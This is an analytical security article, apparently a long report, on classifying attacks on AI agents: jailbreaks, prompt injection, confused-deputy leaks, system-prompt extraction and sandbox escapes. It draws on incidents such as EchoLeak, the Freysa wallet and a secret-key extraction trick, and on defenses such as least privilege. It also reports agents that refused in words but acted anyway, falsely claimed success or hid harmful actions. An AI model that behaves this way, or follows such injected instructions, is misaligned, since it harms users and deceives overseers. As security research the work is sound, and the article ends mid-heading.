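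Some attackers can trigger an agent without writing any instructions. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The attack used no malicious text, so training the model to recognize such text would not have helped.

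### Why harmless steps can leak data

Retrieving a file, updating an email address and loading an image are all routine tasks. Vendors train models to refuse requests such as writing ransomware, but a model could refuse all of these and still leak a customer's address. The attacker may be breaking the vendor's usage policy, as in request B on a Claude-based agent, but data can leak even when nobody breaks the policy.

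Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which an employee's assistant passed a legitimate planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read more than the employee was allowed to see, and its answer went back through the assistant. Although the question included no request for private data, restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. All ten models leaked at least once, and four did so in every run.

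The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did in the 90 runs. The models showed some discretion in the 30 human resources runs, where they never revealed anyone's pay, although they revealed performance ratings in 21 of them. The results show that polite, well-intentioned questions can be enough to get restricted data out of a badly designed system. The 78% leak rate is not an estimate for real companies, because the researchers deliberately made the system vulnerable. For example, they told the specialist to trust its colleague and left its data tool without limits on individual fields.

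Filtering the answers would not reliably stop the leaks. Ma and colleagues placed distinctive markers in the restricted fields, but a search for those exact markers found only 32 of the 70 leaks. In many of the others, the model had paraphrased the information.

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be unsafe together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company. With both permissions, the agent can send the documents to a stranger. A system that checks each action separately will allow both steps.

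### How well models protect their own permissions

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) suggests that models often fail to recognize attacks when deployers leave these decisions to them. It tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average when the agent decided what to do one step at a time, and 79% when it planned its work in advance. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complex instructions.

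Newer models can resist familiar attacks much better. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no added defense. A filter that detects injected instructions reduced this to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the researchers generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% succeeded. That rate may be tolerable for an assistant that recommends recipes, but it is a greater risk when an attacker can send hundreds of emails and needs only one to work.

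### Controls outside the model

Deployers can instead limit what happens after a model makes a mistake. One way is to carry the user's permissions through every step of the agent's work. Ma and colleagues tested this in their simulated company by attaching the employee's permissions to the question when the assistant passed it on. In 20 new runs, the specialist's answers exposed no restricted information, and the employee always got a response to the original question. The comparison is imperfect because the new runs used one model and the original 90 used ten, but the drop from 78% to zero is large and fits the permission calculation for request B.

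Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarizes invoices does not need a payment tool. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In one defense, a model used the user's request to choose the relevant tools before the agent started work. With this defense, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defense. A classifier that looked for malicious instructions allowed a similar 7.9% of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks.

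These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. The method also relies partly on a model's judgment, though the model chooses before it reads anything the attacker has written. The method can't separate reading from sending when the user's task needs both.

Muruaga's system addresses that combination. Software outside the model records what the agent has done during a session and checks each new action against the record. If the agent has read confidential data, for instance, the software can block it from sending an external message. The deployer has to specify which combinations to prohibit.

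To test the control, Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already fooled the model. He inserted the attacker's desired action after the agent's first legitimate tool call. This is a demanding test because the model gets no chance to notice the attack. Without the control, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on which of AgentDojo's four areas was tested. With it, none did. The control also stopped all 544 data theft attempts from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

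The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Some loss is hard to avoid, because people sometimes want an agent to read a confidential document and send it to someone outside the company. A deployer could require a person to approve those cases, but this would mean more interruptions.

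Preventing leaks does not stop attacks that delete or alter data, so Muruaga added a check on whether each action fits a task that the user declares at the start. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that delete data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that alter it. The system does not examine every detail of an action, so if the task is to pay an invoice, an attacker may still be able to change the payee. Its guarantees also apply only within a single session, so an agent could get around them by saving a secret to its memory in one session and emailing it in a later one.

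A deployer also has to find every way that data can leave. In EchoLeak, data left Copilot when the browser loaded an image, so a control that watched only tool calls would have missed it. Reddy and Gujral recommend stricter limits on the addresses a browser may contact, and access rules that depend on where each piece of text came from. They also suggest keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's context, though that would make some questions harder to answer, such as whether a supplier's emailed quote matches the company's budget.

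## Is unlocking a refused capability a form of privilege escalation?

Request B, in which a customer gets another shopper's address, is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, because the retailer never gave the customer a right to see that record. Request A, in which a customer jailbreaks the support agent into planning a break-in, is harder to classify. The customer gets help that the vendor forbids but does not obviously gain any privilege.

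### Jailbreaking as a stage of an attack

Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi make the fullest case for calling it escalation in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Their word "promptware" means prompts that behave like malware, using an application's own permissions to carry out an attacker's plan. A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to find places to stop it. Theirs has seven:

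1. Initial access: the attacker gets instructions into the text that the model reads, for example through an email.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model past the rules that would make it refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the instructions make the model find out which files, tools and services it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions settle in the agent's memory, or in a document it will read again.
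5. Command and control: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker over the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or does whatever else they came to do.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. They may not need the escalation stage if the injected instructions require only actions the model would take anyway.

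Brodt and colleagues accept that a language model has no user accounts or administrator in the conventional sense. They use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or the application's instructions restrict. A jailbreak crosses the boundary between what the model will do and what it can do. The essay version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* compares this to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

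Unlocking a refused capability somewhat resembles privilege escalation. In both cases, an attacker who already has some access to a system gets past a barrier and can then do more with it. A malicious email that reaches the model, for example, achieves little if the model refuses to act on it.

The definition fits best when a deployer relies on refusal to protect something valuable. Freysa, for example, was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions not to release the money. Only the agent's refusal protected the wallet. Its creators invited the public to try to overcome that refusal, and in November 2024 the 482nd attempt got the agent to transfer about $47,000.

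### What the 36 cases contain

Brodt and colleagues applied their chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In one, researchers put a malicious prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. This attack covered five stages of the chain, omitting reconnaissance and command and control.

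The February 10, 2026 version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the case-by-case table. Seven of the 22 date from 2024 and the other 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches the count for the later period alone. No attack covered more than five stages.

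The cases are good evidence that attacks on agents can have many stages, but weaker evidence that the second stage is usually a jailbreak in the sense of request A. The table lists a privilege escalation entry for 33 of the 36 cases. Twelve of these entries are "control bypass" and ten are "instruction override", in which the attacker's text displaces earlier instructions. Only two are role-play jailbreaks. The entry for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is "Auto RAG mix", which refers to how Copilot retrieves text, not to a refusal it abandoned.

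The outcomes of these attacks also resemble request B more than request A. Only one of the 36 cases ended with the model producing harmful content for the attacker, who had disguised the request as ASCII art. Most of the others ended with stolen data or with the attacker's code running on a victim's system.

### MITRE classifies jailbreaks by their aim

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, separates an attacker's technique from the purpose it serves. In the July 2026 release, jailbreaking is one technique with several possible purposes. It counts as "defense evasion" when the attacker wants the model to reveal information or write harmful content, and as privilege escalation when the attacker wants to invoke the agent's tools or have it perform actions. An attacker can also jailbreak an agent to use it as a channel for controlling a compromised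 system.

Under this scheme, a customer who gets the support agent to explain a break-in has evaded a defense. If the agent also runs the attack code with its own tool, the same jailbreak counts as privilege escalation. That label is odd in the retailer's case, because any customer can already get the agent to run small programs, such as one that calculates a refund. MITRE's entry on tool use contains a better reason for the label. Deployers may give agents tools that users cannot reach directly, and an attacker who manipulates the agent can use them, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

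MITRE defines privilege escalation for conventional attacks as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, and *ATLAS* repeats the definition. Its examples range from full administrator rights to permission to perform one specific function. Getting an agent to run a forbidden database query for a customer could fit the last example, but getting it to write a phishing email does not, because writing an email requires no permission on any network.

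"Defense evasion" is also an imperfect label. MITRE defines it as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which fits evading a classifier better than persuading a model to stop refusing.

In one case in MITRE's catalog, the jailbreak and the unauthorized access are separate steps. Researchers tested Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in response to activity in a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. They planted a request for a secret key, disguised as a compliance review. They also told Claude to leave off the key's recognizable first characters, which got around its refusal to print such keys. MITRE labels the jailbreak "defense evasion" and obtaining the key "credential access". It labels none of the attack's 11 steps privilege escalation.

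### Why the customer gains no new rights

Before the jailbreak in request A, the customer can see their own orders and ask the agent to calculate a refund. The jailbreak changes only whether the model will help. The customer's account still has the same role and can access the same database records, and they will probably have to jailbreak the model again if they start a new conversation.

The customer may then break into the other company, but the jailbreak itself gives them no rights there. The same was true of the espionage group of 2025.

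The point is clearer with models that people run on their own computers. MITRE counts it as jailbreaking when someone removes a model's refusals by altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A person who does this to a downloaded model unlocks the same sort of help as the retailer's customer, but had no higher privilege to gain because they were already the computer's administrator and had complete control over the model.

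Another objection is that refusal is only a tendency. An access check looks up whether a user has a right and returns the same result each time, whereas a model may refuse a request once and comply on the next attempt. Brodt and colleagues concede this. They discuss five kinds of defense for the escalation stage, including safety training, and rate every one as making an attack less likely rather than preventing it. But they list running the agent's actions in an isolated environment as a preventive measure for the final stage.

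This objection is weaker than it looks, because some attacks on conventional software also succeed only some of the time. Siu and colleagues mention attacks that depend on timing, in which someone replaces a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Those attacks still break an exact rule, though, while refusals often have no exact rule behind them. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets an answer to one may have gained nothing that the usage policy forbids.

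### Requests A and B in formal terms

The framework of Siu and colleagues, which supplied the sets *R* and *O*, allows a more exact comparison. It combines four conditions that an action must meet to be secure. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a<sub>t</sub>* | The agent's action at step *t*: a tool call or a message |
| *p* | The user's request |
| *Tr<sub>t−1</sub>* | The record of earlier actions and their results |
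| *M<sub>t</sub>*, *E<sub>t</sub>* | The agent's memory, and the state of the systems around it |
| *S*, *S<sub>auth,t</sub>* | All sources of information, including users, files, tools and the agent; and those whose identity the system has confirmed at step *t* |
| *R*, *G* | Permissions, as pairs of sources; and the permission graph (*S*, *R*) |
| *C<sub>t</sub>* | The full context: (*p*, *Tr<sub>t−1</sub>*, *M<sub>t</sub>*, *E<sub>t</sub>*, *S<sub>auth,t</sub>*, *G*) |
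| *O* | The objectives that the agent may pursue |
| *H<sub>p</sub>*, *o<sub>0</sub>* | A function that works out the objective of a request, and its result: *o<sub>0</sub>* = *H<sub>p</sub>*(*p*) |
| *H<sub>Tr</sub>*, *H<sub>a</sub>* | Functions that return 1 if the record so far, or the next action, serves the objective, and 0 if not |
| *f*, *I*, *X* | The model; a function that finds which inputs acted as instructions; and those inputs: *X* = *I*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *f*, *M<sub>t</sub>*, *p*, *Tr<sub>t−1</sub>*) |
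| *L* | A function that traces an input to its sources |
| *y*, *D* | The data that the action sends, and its destinations (Siu and colleagues write *x* and **s′**) |

An action *a<sub>t</sub>* is secure in the context *C<sub>t</sub>* if and only if all four conditions hold:

1. Task alignment: *o<sub>0</sub>* ∈ *O* and *H<sub>Tr</sub>*(*Tr<sub>t−1</sub>*, *o<sub>0</sub>*) = 1.
2. Action alignment: *H<sub>a</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *Tr<sub>t−1</sub>*, *o<sub>0</sub>*) = 1.
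3. Source authorization: for every *x* in *X* and every *s* in *L*(*x*), either *s* ∈ *S<sub>auth,t</sub>* or *H<sub>a</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *Tr<sub>t−1</sub>*, *o<sub>0</sub>*) = 1.
4. Data isolation: for every *s* in *L*(*y*) and every *s′* in *D*, (*s*, *s′*) ∈ *R*.

Real systems can only approximate these functions, but a person can work out what the functions should return for simple requests. Siu and colleagues define *H<sub>p</sub>* as a function whose results all lie in *O*, which would make a jailbreak impossible. The definition first needs a correction that lets *H<sub>p</sub>* return forbidden objectives too.

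Suppose that the customer has logged in, and that looking up a delivery address is an allowed objective for a support agent. The conditions then give these results:

| Condition | Request A: help breaking into another company | Request B: another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Fails: the objective is outside *O* | Holds |
| Action alignment | Holds: writing the attack code serves the objective | Holds: looking up the address serves the objective |
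| Source authorization | Holds: the customer has logged in | Holds: the customer has logged in |
| Data isolation | Holds: the agent may send its own text to the customer | Fails: the customer may not receive this record |

Each request fails only one condition, and the condition is different for each. Request A fails only one as long as the agent just gives advice and writes code. If the agent attacked the other company's servers itself, it would also be sending data to a destination without permission.

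The result for request A also depends on *H<sub>p</sub>* identifying what the customer really wants. If *H<sub>p</sub>* used only the wording of the request, an intruder who claimed to be running an authorized test could be assigned an allowed objective and pass all four conditions.

For request B, the framework's table contradicts its written explanation. Siu and colleagues write that a confused deputy attack violates source authorization because the agent does something that the person giving the command has no right to do. But condition 3 tests only whether the system has identified that person, not what they are allowed to do, so a logged-in customer passes.

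The customer would pass even without logging in. Condition 2 already requires *H<sub>a</sub>* = 1, and condition 3 holds whenever *H<sub>a</sub>* = 1, so condition 3 can never be the only one to fail. This affects another of the framework's examples, in which a recipe website tells a cooking agent which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation of source authorization. Under their formula, however, it passes condition 3 because the purchase serves the user's task, though it might still fail condition 4.

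Request B therefore fails only the data isolation condition, but it can do so at either of two points. To look up the address, the agent sends the database a query containing the other customer's order number. If that number counts as coming from the requesting customer, the query itself violates data isolation, because that customer has no permission to reach the record. If the whole query counts as the agent's own text, the violation occurs only when the agent sends the address to the requesting customer.

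The difference matters to a deployer because, under the second reading, the private record has already reached the model and the deployer has to catch it in the reply, which Ma and colleagues found unreliable. The formula would be better with the added condition that (user, *r*) ∈ *R* for every resource *r* the action uses. This would stop request B at the lookup and make the formula match the written explanation.

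### Could a skill count as a resource?

Siu and colleagues describe the confused deputy as a route to privilege escalation, but they do not call jailbreaks privilege escalation, partly because they represent forbidden help as an objective. Their notation can also represent a jailbreak as privilege escalation. Let *e* be the ability to write exploits, and let the vendor decide which users have the pair (user, *e*). A jailbreak then has the same form as a confused deputy: (user, *e*) ∉ *R*, but (agent, *e*) ∈ *R*.

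Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, which gives some support to the view that unlocking a refused capability is privilege escalation. If a member of the public jailbreaks Fable 5 into doing the kind of work that Anthropic reserves for partners, a higher tier of customer, that looks a good deal like vertical escalation.

The analogy with privilege escalation fails for help that the vendor gives to nobody, such as designing a bioweapon, because there is no higher account whose rights the attacker could acquire. It also leaves out the consent that security work requires. A penetration tester may attack a client's network but not a stranger's, so knowing which users may write exploits is not enough to decide whether a particular attack is allowed. Skills are also harder to separate from one another than customer records in a database,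 because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

If every breach of the vendor's usage policy counted as privilege escalation, the term would no longer distinguish gaining access to something new from misusing something one already has. A defender of the label could reply that the vendor owns the model and permits its use only within the policy, so anyone who breaks the policy exceeds the owner's permission. But that reasoning would also apply to breaches that required no trick.

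### Owners who jailbreak their phones

People jailbroke phones before they jailbroke language models. Apple restricts which software an iPhone can run. In August 2010, a website called JailbreakMe let owners remove this restriction by opening a page in the phone's browser. The site used a flaw in how the phone handled fonts in PDF files to run its own code, then a second flaw to gain system privileges. Apple fixed both flaws later that month.

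In technical terms this was conventional privilege escalation, because code that started with limited rights gained nearly complete control of the device. But the phone's owner had chosen to do it, and defied Apple's policy without entering anyone else's system or taking anyone else's data. A criminal could have used the same two flaws in a malicious page to take over visitors' phones, and the code would have gained the same rights without the owners' consent.

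One act can therefore both break a maker's policy and escalate privileges. Whether it also violates the owner's permission depends on who does it and to whose device. Someone who jailbreaks a language model, like the phone owner, wants a product to do what its maker forbids. Jailbreaking a phone gives programs rights they did not have before, and the change can outlast the browser session. The prompt in request A gets the support agent to write attack code but changes no permissions, so it does not escalate privileges.

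The repairs differ too. Apple corrected the two faulty pieces of code, and that method stopped working on updated phones. A vendor can train its model to resist a particular prompt, but Brodt and colleagues expect attackers to keep finding others because safety training never becomes a fixed boundary.

### Where the word helps and where it misleads

Request A is not privilege escalation in the ordinary sense of privilege. A jailbreak can lead to escalation when it gets an agent to use access that the user lacks, and MITRE's division by aim comes close to capturing this. But the user then gains rights because of how the deployer set up the agent's access, and would gain the same rights if the agent complied without a jailbreak.

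The kill chain's use of the term is still useful for planning. It encourages defenders to assume that malicious text will reach the model and that refusals will sometimes fail, and therefore to limit what an attacker can do next. It also gives AI researchers and security teams a shared vocabulary for multi-stage attacks.

Comparing a jailbreak to an administrator account overstates the access a jailbreak gives. An administrator can usually reach everything on a system. The essay version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a jailbreak as unlocking the model's full capability, but many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. Even a full jailbreak cannot give an agent a tool or a password that its deployer withheld.

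Placing jailbreaking second in the chain could also mislead a deployer into thinking that attackers must jailbreak an agent before they can steal from it. The people who hijacked Instagram accounts just asked for a password reset. Siu and colleagues note that an agent can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct prompt injection, because the attacker may want something that the model's safety training allows. A retailer that overlooked this might press its vendor for stricter refusals but leave the agent with a login to a million customer records.

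The opposite mistake is to treat request A as harmless because nobody exceeded their permissions. A security team at the retailer could check its logs, find that the customer saw only their own orders, and close the case while the customer uses the agent's code against the other company.

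## How should an attack be classified when it does both?

Some attacks involve both a forbidden capability and somebody else's system. Suppose a customer jailbreaks the retailer's support agent into writing attack code and running it against the retailer's own order database. The customer has obtained hacking help that the vendor forbids, as well as other shoppers' records. A single label for this incident would leave out either the vendor's share of the problem or the retailer's. Four questions cover both:

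1. Which resources did the attack touch, and who owns them?
2. Was the person behind the request entitled to them?
3. Would the vendor forbid this help even on the requester's own systems?
4. Which safeguard failed, and who can repair it?

An incident involves unauthorized access if the attack reached a system or data that the person was not entitled to. It involves capability unlocking if the vendor would forbid the help even on the requester's own systems. An incident can involve both or neither. The question about safeguards doesn't change the label, but its answer shows who has to fix something.

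The person behind a request is whoever wrote the instruction the agent followed. When an agent obeys a stranger's email, the stranger is behind the request, even though an employee started the task.

Usage policies forbid break-ins, so most unauthorized access also breaks the vendor's rules. The words "even on the requester's own systems" remove this overlap by supposing that the requester owns everything involved. A retailer may look up its own customers' addresses, so request B unlocks no forbidden capability, but Anthropic prohibits ransomware regardless of whose computers it would run on.

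Penetration testing is less clear-cut because Anthropic's policy allows it with the owner's consent, but Fable 5's classifiers block it. A tester who jailbreaks Fable 5 to attack their own network has unlocked a capability, even though nobody is harmed. "Forbid" therefore has to include help that a vendor withholds from that user's account.

Both labels apply in the database example because the customer had no right to the records and the vendor would withhold the attack code from an ordinary user. Each problem needs its own fix. The customer could still get the attack code if the retailer limited the agent's access to the customer's own orders, and might still get the records by asking for them if the vendor stopped the model from writing attack code.

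### Why the method of attack does not settle it

Jailbreaks and prompt injection can each be used to get forbidden help or to access other people's data.

| | The attacker wants forbidden help | The attacker wants someone else's data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the attacker's own chat | A customer uses role-play to get ransomware from a support agent | A patient uses role-play to get another patient's records from a clinic's agent |
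| Prompt injection through planted text | A user puts a request for ransomware on a web page and tells their own agent to follow the page | A stranger's email makes an office assistant leak internal files, as in EchoLeak |

If the web page hijacked a visitor's agent instead, both labels would apply, because the attacker would also be using the visitor's agent without permission.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that control a real computer, instead distinguishes content jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful text, from behavior jailbreaks, which get an agent to carry out dangerous operations. The distinction matters for harm because a filter can hold back text but cannot restore deleted files. But it does not separate unlocking forbidden capabilities from gaining unauthorized access, since malware code and another customer's address are both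 text, even though only the address belongs to someone who has not agreed to share it.

The *LITMUS* tasks include stopping a computer's remote login service, adding a key that lets someone log in as administrator, and emailing a login token to an unknown address. The computer's owner might have good reasons for the first two, but *LITMUS* treats every instruction as harmful and doesn't specify whether the simulated user is entitled to give it.

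Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.64% of the 117 basic tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 71.51%. These figures are worrying if the instructions come from an intruder, but they do not measure the rate of either unauthorized access or capability unlocking. The full set of 819 tests adds six altered versions of each task. Some include a false claim, such as that the work is a security exercise, while others place the instructions in a file or on a web page.

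*LITMUS* is more useful for establishing what an attack touched. The researchers compared the computer's state after each conversation with the agent's reply. Depending on the model, the agent refused in words but completed the operation in 2.9% to 4.8% of cases. In another 4.6% to 6.0%, it claimed success but had changed nothing. Some of these mismatches may be grading errors, because human reviewers disagreed with the automated judge of the agent's words in 4.0% of cases and with the judge of its actions in 2.0%. Even so, an investigator should rely on system records rather than the agent's account of what it did.

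### Malware run by a victim's agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a comment in the project tells the agent to download and run a program from an attacker's website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that included attacks like this. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the coding scenarios, it was 2.5%.

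This is unauthorized access because the attacker has no right to use the developer's computer. It doesn't unlock a forbidden capability, since the vendor would let the developer download and run a program, and the attacker had already written the malware without the model's help. If the comment also told the agent to write the malware, the attack would do both.

In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about half of those. The 16% figure is the better measure of unauthorized access, because the attacker has used the developer's computer whether or not the developer notices.

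The vendor can train the model to ignore instructions in comments, and the developer can run the agent in an isolated environment or require approval for downloaded programs. The competition's organizers asked vendors to switch off additional filters, so it tested only the models' own resistance. The organizers also showed attackers the conversation in advance, which made the attacks easier than they would usually be in practice.

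### A secret protected only by an instruction

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another public competition, which included an agent that worked as a medical clerk. Its tool could retrieve the records of any of 100 patients. The only protection for those records was an instruction telling the agent never to retrieve or discuss any except the current user's.

An attacker who talks the clerk out of this rule has used a jailbreak, but the result is unauthorized access because the patient is not entitled to anyone else's records. The vendor would not object to a clinic looking up its own patients, so no forbidden capability is involved.

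A patient may see only the records the clinic permits, even if the clinic enforces that rule poorly. One could argue that a clinic that gives its agent every record has, in practice, made them available to anyone who asks, but a visitor is not entitled to read the files in a cabinet just because it is unlocked. The instruction to the agent is good evidence of what the clinic permits, even though it does little to protect the records.

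The clinic can repair this as the retailer would, by making the tool accept only the logged-in patient's number.

Other instructions protect no data. One scenario in the same competition involved getting an agent to speak a language its instructions prohibited. Like getting a support agent to write a school essay, this is neither kind of escalation.

Attacks that break business rules are harder to classify. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tests airline and retail agents against malicious users who try to get them to break company policy. Such a user may be allowed to request refunds through the agent, but only under certain conditions. Obtaining a refund without meeting those conditions could count as unauthorized use of the refund tool or as ordinary fraud that deceives the agent. In either case, the company should check the conditions in ordinary code before it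 pays.

### An agent that breaks out of its sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's programs can reach. Breaking out of one is usually privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, because the programs gain rights that the sandbox's operator withheld. Whether the breakout is also an attack depends on who wanted it and who owns the computer outside the sandbox.

If a customer gets a retailer's agent to exploit a flaw in its sandbox and reach the retailer's servers, both labels apply. The customer has no right to access the servers, and vendors such as Anthropic withhold help with exploiting flaws from ordinary users of their strongest models. A researcher who gets an agent to escape onto their own computer has at most unlocked a capability. If an agent escapes without anyone asking it to, neither label applies, because there is no attacker. The operator still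 has to repair the flaw, and the vendor still has to find out why the model tried to escape.

Gray Swan, which ran both competitions, monitors its tests for this kind of escape, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Its rules require a human participant to direct every agent, and it bars people who ignore an agent doing things it shouldn't. These rules make someone responsible for stopping an escape, but they don't prove that a participant intended one.

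### A leaked system prompt

A system prompt is the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, usually hidden from the user. In the 2025 competition, several agents had instructions not to reveal theirs. A user who extracts the prompt obtains the deployer's text without permission, which is technically unauthorized access. It involves no forbidden capability, because the deployer could read its own prompt freely.

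The consequences of a leaked system prompt depend on what it contains. A prompt that tells a support agent to be polite is of little use to an attacker, but one that contains a database password could lead to a second, much more serious case of unauthorized access. Even a prompt without passwords can help an attacker write a convincing imitation. One of the most common strategies in the competition was to insert a fake system prompt, sometimes with only one exception added to the rules.

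The deployer can fix this by keeping passwords out of the prompt and enforcing important rules elsewhere. The vendor can train the model to keep the prompt confidential, but the model must read the prompt to follow it, so a determined user may be able to extract it.

### Accounts for vetted security users

The hardest case to classify is a stolen or falsely obtained account in a program for vetted security professionals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 both companies were moving toward selective access, in which they give approved defenders abilities that they withhold from the public.

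Anthropic still offers one model in two versions, now Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, each loosening the cyber safeguards for a different kind of work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
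| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI reduces refusals on certain models for approved users, but an organization with Red approval still needs separate permission to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work.

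These programs make a capability look much more like a resource with an access list. The vendor decides which accounts may use it, the decision persists across conversations, and the vendor can revoke it. Anthropic tells companies with several tiers to treat each grant "like any other privileged access". Such a grant avoids the objections that a jailbreak isn't privilege escalation because it changes no account's rights and because a refusal is only a tendency.

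How far the comparison holds depends on how someone gets the restricted help:

| Route | Right to use the account | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing an approved user's login | None | The customer's protection of its logins |
| Lying on the application | Granted on false information | The vendor's vetting |
| Using an approved account against a stranger's network | Yes, but not for this purpose | Monitoring, and the target's own defenses |
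| Jailbreaking the public version | Yes, with the public version's limits | Refusal training and classifiers |

Using a stolen login is unauthorized access because the account belongs to somebody else, as when the ShinyHunters group used a stolen API key. An approved account also lacks some of the safeguards on ordinary accounts, so a thief who steals one may get restricted help without a jailbreak. The attack then counts as both unauthorized access and unlocking forbidden capabilities.

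The vendors defend these accounts with ordinary access controls. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and has organizations replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access, the lowest tier. OpenAI's program terms forbid customers from sharing their approved logins and keys with third parties and require them to report suspected unauthorized use immediately.

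Someone who lies on an application to a vendor gets a genuine account, and the login system correctly identifies its owner. The failure happened earlier, when the vendor believed the application. OpenAI's terms treat false information as a material breach of the agreement. The lie counts as capability unlocking because it obtains help that the vendor meant to withhold. Whether it is also unauthorized access depends on whether permission obtained by fraud counts as permission.

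An approved tester who attacks a stranger's network has permission to use the model but not to attack the network. OpenAI states on its Daybreak help page that approval does not authorize work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A thief who uses a stolen account to break into a bank gains unauthorized access twice, first to the account and then to the bank.

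The comparison is weakest for someone who jailbreaks the public version. They may get some of the same help as an approved user, but their account keeps its ordinary limits and the vendor has no stolen login to cancel. The fix is better training or classifiers, as with any other jailbreak.

Even a legitimate grant differs from permission to open a file, because it makes refusals less likely without removing them all. Both companies warn approved users that safeguards may still block some requests. Anthropic also forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and certain other uses in every tier, so a thief who wants help with those may need a jailbreak as well. What a grant covers can also change with each new model, whereas a customer's right to their own order history doesn't depend on which model the shop uses. For example, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires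 Red.

An incident in April 2026 shows that attackers can gain unauthorized access to a model without unlocking forbidden capabilities. A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group guessed where the model was located. A security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* said the users had reportedly just changed a model name.

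Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, describes a program that relied on keeping the model within secure partner and vendor environments. If the reports are right, one of those environments did not check whether its users were entitled to this particular model, so a group gained unauthorized access without having to jailbreak the model. The group reportedly kept using the model but not for cyberattacks, so there is little evidence that it obtained any forbidden help, although it could have asked for some. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's environment, and any repair would have to start there.

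### What a single success rate hides

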